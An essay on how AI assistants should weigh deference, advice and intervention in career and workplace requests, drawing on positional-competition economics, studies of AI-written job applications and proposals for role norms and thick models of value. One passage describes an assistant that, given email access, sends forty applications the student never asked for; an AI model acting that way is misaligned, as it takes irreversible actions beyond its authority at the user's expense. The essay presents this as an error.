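For most requests, the best default seems to be to help and to mention once the relevant facts about how AI is changing work. If the assistant says nothing, people may decide without knowing those facts, which is the main problem with silence. Mentioning them has few drawbacks and still leaves the decision to the person. The assistant does need to notice what people already know.

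Among the replies in the bottom row, the manager's is the most worrying, because only he can't see what the assistant has done.

### When more is at stake

A homework task is a low-stakes test of the same policies. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) describe a student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam. A system told only to be helpful might give her the answers so she passes, refuse so she learns, or explain the concepts and let her work out the answers. If the exam forbids getting answers from an assistant, providing them would help her cheat at her classmates' expense, so the assistant should explain the concepts instead. For an ungraded exercise, the assistant can give her the answers if she wants them.

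It may not even be worth asking her which she wants. Suppose a question takes a minute to answer and changes one person's plan in fifty. If the change saves half an hour of wasted work, the question saves 36 seconds on average, less than the minute it takes. After fifty exercises, though, the student may be about to start a job she can't do, so a single remark about it would be reasonable.

Suppose the translator asks for help enrolling on a speech therapy degree that costs €30,000. If the same one-minute question stops one person in fifty from wasting the fee, it saves an average of €600 per person asked. The assistant can therefore justify asking several questions, such as whether she has ever watched a therapist work. Keeping her options open is also more useful here than with homework, because a week in a clinic costs almost nothing compared with the degree. If she still wants to enrol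 after answering, the assistant should help her with the form.

The stakes are also higher when the assistant acts without being asked. Suppose the student has given it access to her email and told it that she wants to reach partnership. One night it sends applications to forty firms. The assistant deferred to her about the goal but used its own judgment about how to pursue it, since she never asked it to apply anywhere. Any of those firms that considers only one application a year from each candidate won't consider another from her that year. The assistant should have prepared the applications and shown her the list before sending them. If she finds that tedious, she could authorise it to apply to any litigation firm in her city.

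Helping one student send forty applications also affects other people. If every student's assistant did this, firms would have far more applications to read but no more jobs to offer.

### Ten managers and one post

The manager's request has this problem even if his assistant does nothing wrong. The economist Fred Hirsch argued that growth can never satisfy everyone's desire for a leading position (Hirsch (1976), in *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*). He distinguished the material economy, where rising productivity can keep increasing supply, from the positional economy. The positional economy covers things, including positions at work, that are scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense or that suffer from crowding, according to the definition the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche* quotes from his book. The Harvard Crimson (1977) explained the idea with a man at a circus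 who stands on tiptoe to see better, until everyone else does the same and nobody sees better than before.

Hirsch may have exaggerated how much of working life is like this. *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, an essay from 2016, objects that good jobs are positional mostly at the very top, because neither the number of companies nor the number of posts inside them is fixed. A growing company may have room for the manager if he wants to lead people, but growth won't help if he wants the single post of director there.

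In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005), the economist Robert Frank explains why people put too much effort into such contests. Most people say they would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house among smaller ones than a 4,000-square-foot house among larger ones. They care much less about whether their holidays are longer than other people's, as Solnick and Hemenway also found. This difference leads them to spend too much on houses and take too little leisure. If they cared equally about relative position in both, the two concerns would cancel out. Frank compares this to an arms race, in which each country buys weapons to keep up with its rival and neither ends up safer. The manager likewise gives up evenings, which he would enjoy whatever his colleagues did, for a better chance at something only one of them can have.

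In an invented example, ten managers compete for a post worth 100 to each of them, and the company in effect picks the winner by lottery. With one ticket each, every manager has an expected gain of 10. A manager can get a second ticket by working harder, but the extra effort is equivalent to losing 4.

| | He makes the extra effort | He doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| None of the other nine do | 14.2 | 10 |
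| All of the other nine do | 6 | 5.3 |

If he alone makes the effort, he holds two of eleven tickets, which are worth 18.2, or 14.2 after subtracting 4 for the effort. If everyone makes it, he holds two of twenty, so his chance is back to one in ten and he ends up with 6. If he alone then stopped, he would hold one of nineteen, worth about 5.3. He therefore does better by making the effort whatever the others do, and all ten end up with 6 instead of the 10 they would have had if nobody had made it.

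Deferring to each person can leave all of them worse off, even if nobody's wishes are confused or outdated. An assistant that tells each of the ten managers to try harder gives each one good advice. Stating the facts wouldn't help, because a manager who fully understands the table still does better by making the effort. Asking him whether he really wants the post wouldn't help either if he does want it.

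Making the work easier doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose AI cuts the cost of the second ticket from 4 to 1. If the contest stopped there, everyone would get 9. But suppose the managers can now double their tickets again, from two to four, for another 4. Each would gain by doing so, but once they all had, each would get only 5, which is less than before they had the assistant.

However, the effort may benefit someone else. If the managers compete by fixing faults that annoy customers, the company may gain more than the 40 they give up in total, whereas the 40 is lost if they compete by polishing slides. *Polycentric Status Contests* (2025) makes the related point that some positional competitions are worse than others. An assistant that sees only one manager's plan often can't tell which kind of competition he is in.

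The student may be entering such a contest too. Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996) studied why junior lawyers at large firms work such long hours in *Rat Race Redux*. Partners share the firm's income, so they want to promote people who will keep working hard. They judge this partly by billable hours, so juniors work longer than is efficient. The data came from only two firms, but the mechanism is plausible. An assistant that halves the time she needs for a memo may not get her home any earlier if the firm still promotes whoever bills the most.

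### When every application reads well

Job applications give the best evidence of what happens when everyone gets the same help. A carefully tailored letter used to signal an applicant's ability, because writing one took effort that able applicants found easier or more worthwhile. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured the value of this signal on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short coding jobs. Before language models spread, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting her bid by $26, when bids ran from $30 to $250. Afterwards, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

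Galdin and Silbert then simulated the market with no written signals. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. The total benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1%, partly because workers no longer spent time writing proposals.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied a tool on the same website that wrote a tailored letter at one click. Workers with access to the tool got 5.2% more callbacks, though that estimate isn't robust, and the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%. This roughly fits the managers' example, since a few people may gain from the tool while the letter loses its value for everyone. It is a milder case, because the letters took almost no effort to write and the study found no change in overall hiring or wages.

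Employers paid more attention to workers' past records, which could hurt newcomers such as the student. Cui and colleagues also found that the same worker was more likely to get an offer after spending longer editing the AI's draft. People may edit more when a job suits them, so the editing may not be the cause. Still, the finding is a reason for an assistant to ask the student for a detail only she could supply before it writes the letter.

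In experiments on hiring and start-up investing, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (*Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, 2026) found that giving applicants ChatGPT lowered the accuracy of screening by 4% to 9%. But in their model, AI can make applications more or less informative, depending on whether it improves experts' applications more than other people's.

In the wider job market, recruiters now handle about 291 applications for each hire, up from about 100 in early 2021, according to Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026). Applicants use automation to apply, employers use it to sort the applications, and 46% of candidates say they have less faith in the process than they did. The head of the hiring platform Greenhouse told Fortune (2025) that he couldn't remember another time when both applicants and employers were unhappy. Some of the increase in applications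 is probably due to a weaker market for beginners, who apply to more jobs when they can't find one.

### Should assistants, employers or the law fix it?

One developer can't do much about such contests. Suppose it trained its assistant to give less help whenever users compete for rank. The manager's expected gain would drop from 6 to 5.3 and his rivals' would rise slightly, so he would have good reason to switch to another assistant. If all developers did the same, the managers could still compete by giving up their weekends. The developers would also have to decide which ambitions are wasteful.

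On Mill's view, helping the manager to win fairly wrongs nobody. Mill thought that only harm to others justifies restricting anyone's freedom, but he denied that people who lose a competition have a right to be protected from the loss, unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. His view offers a reply to the objection that helping the manager harms his colleagues, and that even a strict rule of deference excludes harm to others.

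Frank's *Are Positional Externalities Different?* uses Mill's principle to argue for collective remedies. Falling behind others can cause practical harm, such as a worse local school, as well as envy. People often can't agree among themselves to stop competing, so Frank suggests something like a charge on pollution. His argument supports changing the rules for everyone, and an assistant can accept it and still help the manager under the present rules.

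Employers are better placed than assistants to reduce wasted effort in job applications because they decide what applicants must submit. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, model an employer who asks for materials that some applicants can polish more easily than others. As those differences grow, the employer learns less from the materials about who would do the job well. An employer who ignores what applicants spend may still require the materials. In an extreme case, applicants spend nearly the whole value of the job on materials that don't affect whom the employer hires, so dropping the requirement would save them that expense and change nothing else.

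When the materials still reveal something, Qian and Yu propose that the employer hire people with the strongest records directly and let some of the others qualify by submitting a report. The report would give the student a chance that a rule based only on experience wouldn't. They assume in their model that, among people with similar records, skill at polishing is unrelated to skill at the job. That is doubtful for a lawyer, who writes for a living.

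Employers could also ask candidates to diagnose unfamiliar systems or reason about trade-offs under uncertainty, as *Performance Manipulation* (2026) suggests. AI systems have become good at both, so this may work only if an employer watches the candidate do it.

The company could also shrink the prize. Shugarman (1978) reports in *The Social Limits of Bourgeois Democracy* that Hirsch's main proposal was to reduce the money people can win by competing for position. Suppose the company makes the director's post worth 45 instead of 100 and divides the other 55 equally among the ten managers. If only one manager bought a second ticket, his expected prize would rise from 4.5 to 8.2, a gain of 3.7 for a cost of 4, so he wouldn't buy one. Each manager would get 4.5 from the draw and 5.5 from the shared money, bringing each back to 10. But the company would lose whatever useful work the contest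 had produced, and it might struggle to attract a good director from outside.

A tax on high incomes would reduce the financial reward for promotion at every company, and a legal limit on working hours would stop managers from competing by giving up weekends. An assistant can't introduce either, and it shouldn't try to get the same effect by weakening the manager's plan without telling him. It can tell him that his rivals will probably respond by working weekends too. If he and his colleagues dislike the contest, it can help them ask the company in writing to ignore weekend work when it chooses a director.

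### Norms for the role of assistant

The five policies so far all start from a user's preferences, which they follow, question or overrule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is the wrong starting point for a general-purpose assistant, because people's preferences change, conflict and depend on one another. They would instead align the assistant with norms that suit its role. We judge a nurse by the standards of nursing, which give a patient's wishes a lot of weight, rather than by those wishes alone. An assistant would still have to learn what each user prefers, but the norms of its role would determine how it used that knowledge.

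The good assistant they describe doesn't assume that it knows what someone values, or that a preference in one setting carries over to another. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice without taking a view on which is best. It recognises that the person's values can take priority over an immediate request, and it lets those values develop without manipulating them. It also respects other people's preferences and values.

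For the student, this means the assistant should not act on its own judgment, since law and public health are plausibly hard to compare. It doesn't settle whether the assistant should state a fact, ask a question or do both. For the translator, it explains why the assistant should leave the drafting to her even when a finished page would be quicker. It helps less if she starts asking for finished pages every day, because someone then has to decide whether her values have changed or she keeps giving in to tiredness.

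The manager's case depends on who sets the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate them, on terms that nobody could reasonably reject. The ten managers might well agree that no assistant should help any of them with the extra effort, since each would then get 10 instead of 6. But their employer could reasonably object if the effort was useful, and so could a manager who needs the help because he is good at the job but bad at interviews. All of them would agree much more easily to ban lying about one another. Where people can't agree and the harm to others is small, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let each person use an assistant that serves his own goals, which leaves the managers competing as before.

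Role norms can also outlast the conditions that formed them. We expect an assistant to be discreet about its employer's ambitions partly because human assistants could lose their jobs for speaking up. That reason doesn't apply to an AI, though people may have other reasons to want it to be discreet.

### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues object that a ranking of preferences doesn't record why anyone holds them. If someone puts her career before her relationships, the ranking looks the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure. They are almost as critical of written instructions such as "be helpful", which a system can interpret differently from one day to the next. They propose "thick" models of value, which record how a person's values connect and justify one another, and which restrict what can count as a value.

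One such model treats values as the criteria people use in choosing, as long as those criteria aren't just a means to something else. A language model finds them by interviewing people about what they pay attention to in a difficult choice. In one study, the choice was how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some people began with a fixed position from the Bible, but on reflection talked about giving her the chance to consult mentors she trusted. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its result were fair. This shows that people accept the method for deciding how a chatbot should behave, but not that it can guide a career.

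The method works well for the translator. If she says she listens for the rhythm of a sentence and checks whether a joke still works, she values these parts of drafting, and a machine draft would take them away. The method may help the manager too. If he mostly wants people to bring him difficult problems, the title is only a means to that, and he could get it in another job.

But suppose he says that he wants to rank above his colleagues. If the model excludes this as a value, its designers have decided that rank isn't worth wanting. If the model includes it, the assistant is back to helping him win. Edelman and colleagues say that their approach restricts the form of values without prescribing their content, but it is hard to see how it could exclude this value on form alone.

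The student's wish might come from both ambition and family pressure, which may be impossible to separate. One test in *Full-Stack Alignment* is whether a new value corrects an error or omission in an old one from the person's own point of view. She might decide that she had cared about prestige because she wanted to be good at something difficult, and that defending people in court would satisfy her better. An assistant could help her see this by asking what she admires in the lawyers she knows. If she still wants partnership afterwards, the paper's model of values doesn't give the assistant any new authority to refuse. Edelman and colleagues warn against assistants that reinforce every impulse and against assistants that guess at people's "true" values. They describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

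They also make a more ambitious suggestion about institutions, which is that intermediaries could bargain on behalf of thousands of users and pay AI companies according to how much users' lives improve by their own standards. If someone could measure that improvement, a developer would earn less from selling ten competing managers ever stronger help that cancels out.

Edelman and colleagues also imagine AI agents that negotiate by making commitments to one another based on shared values. The ten managers' assistants might promise not to help with weekend work, which would bring each manager's expected gain back to 10. But each manager could still raise his expected gain to about 14 by secretly working weekends, and Edelman and colleagues list false commitments among the problems they haven't solved.
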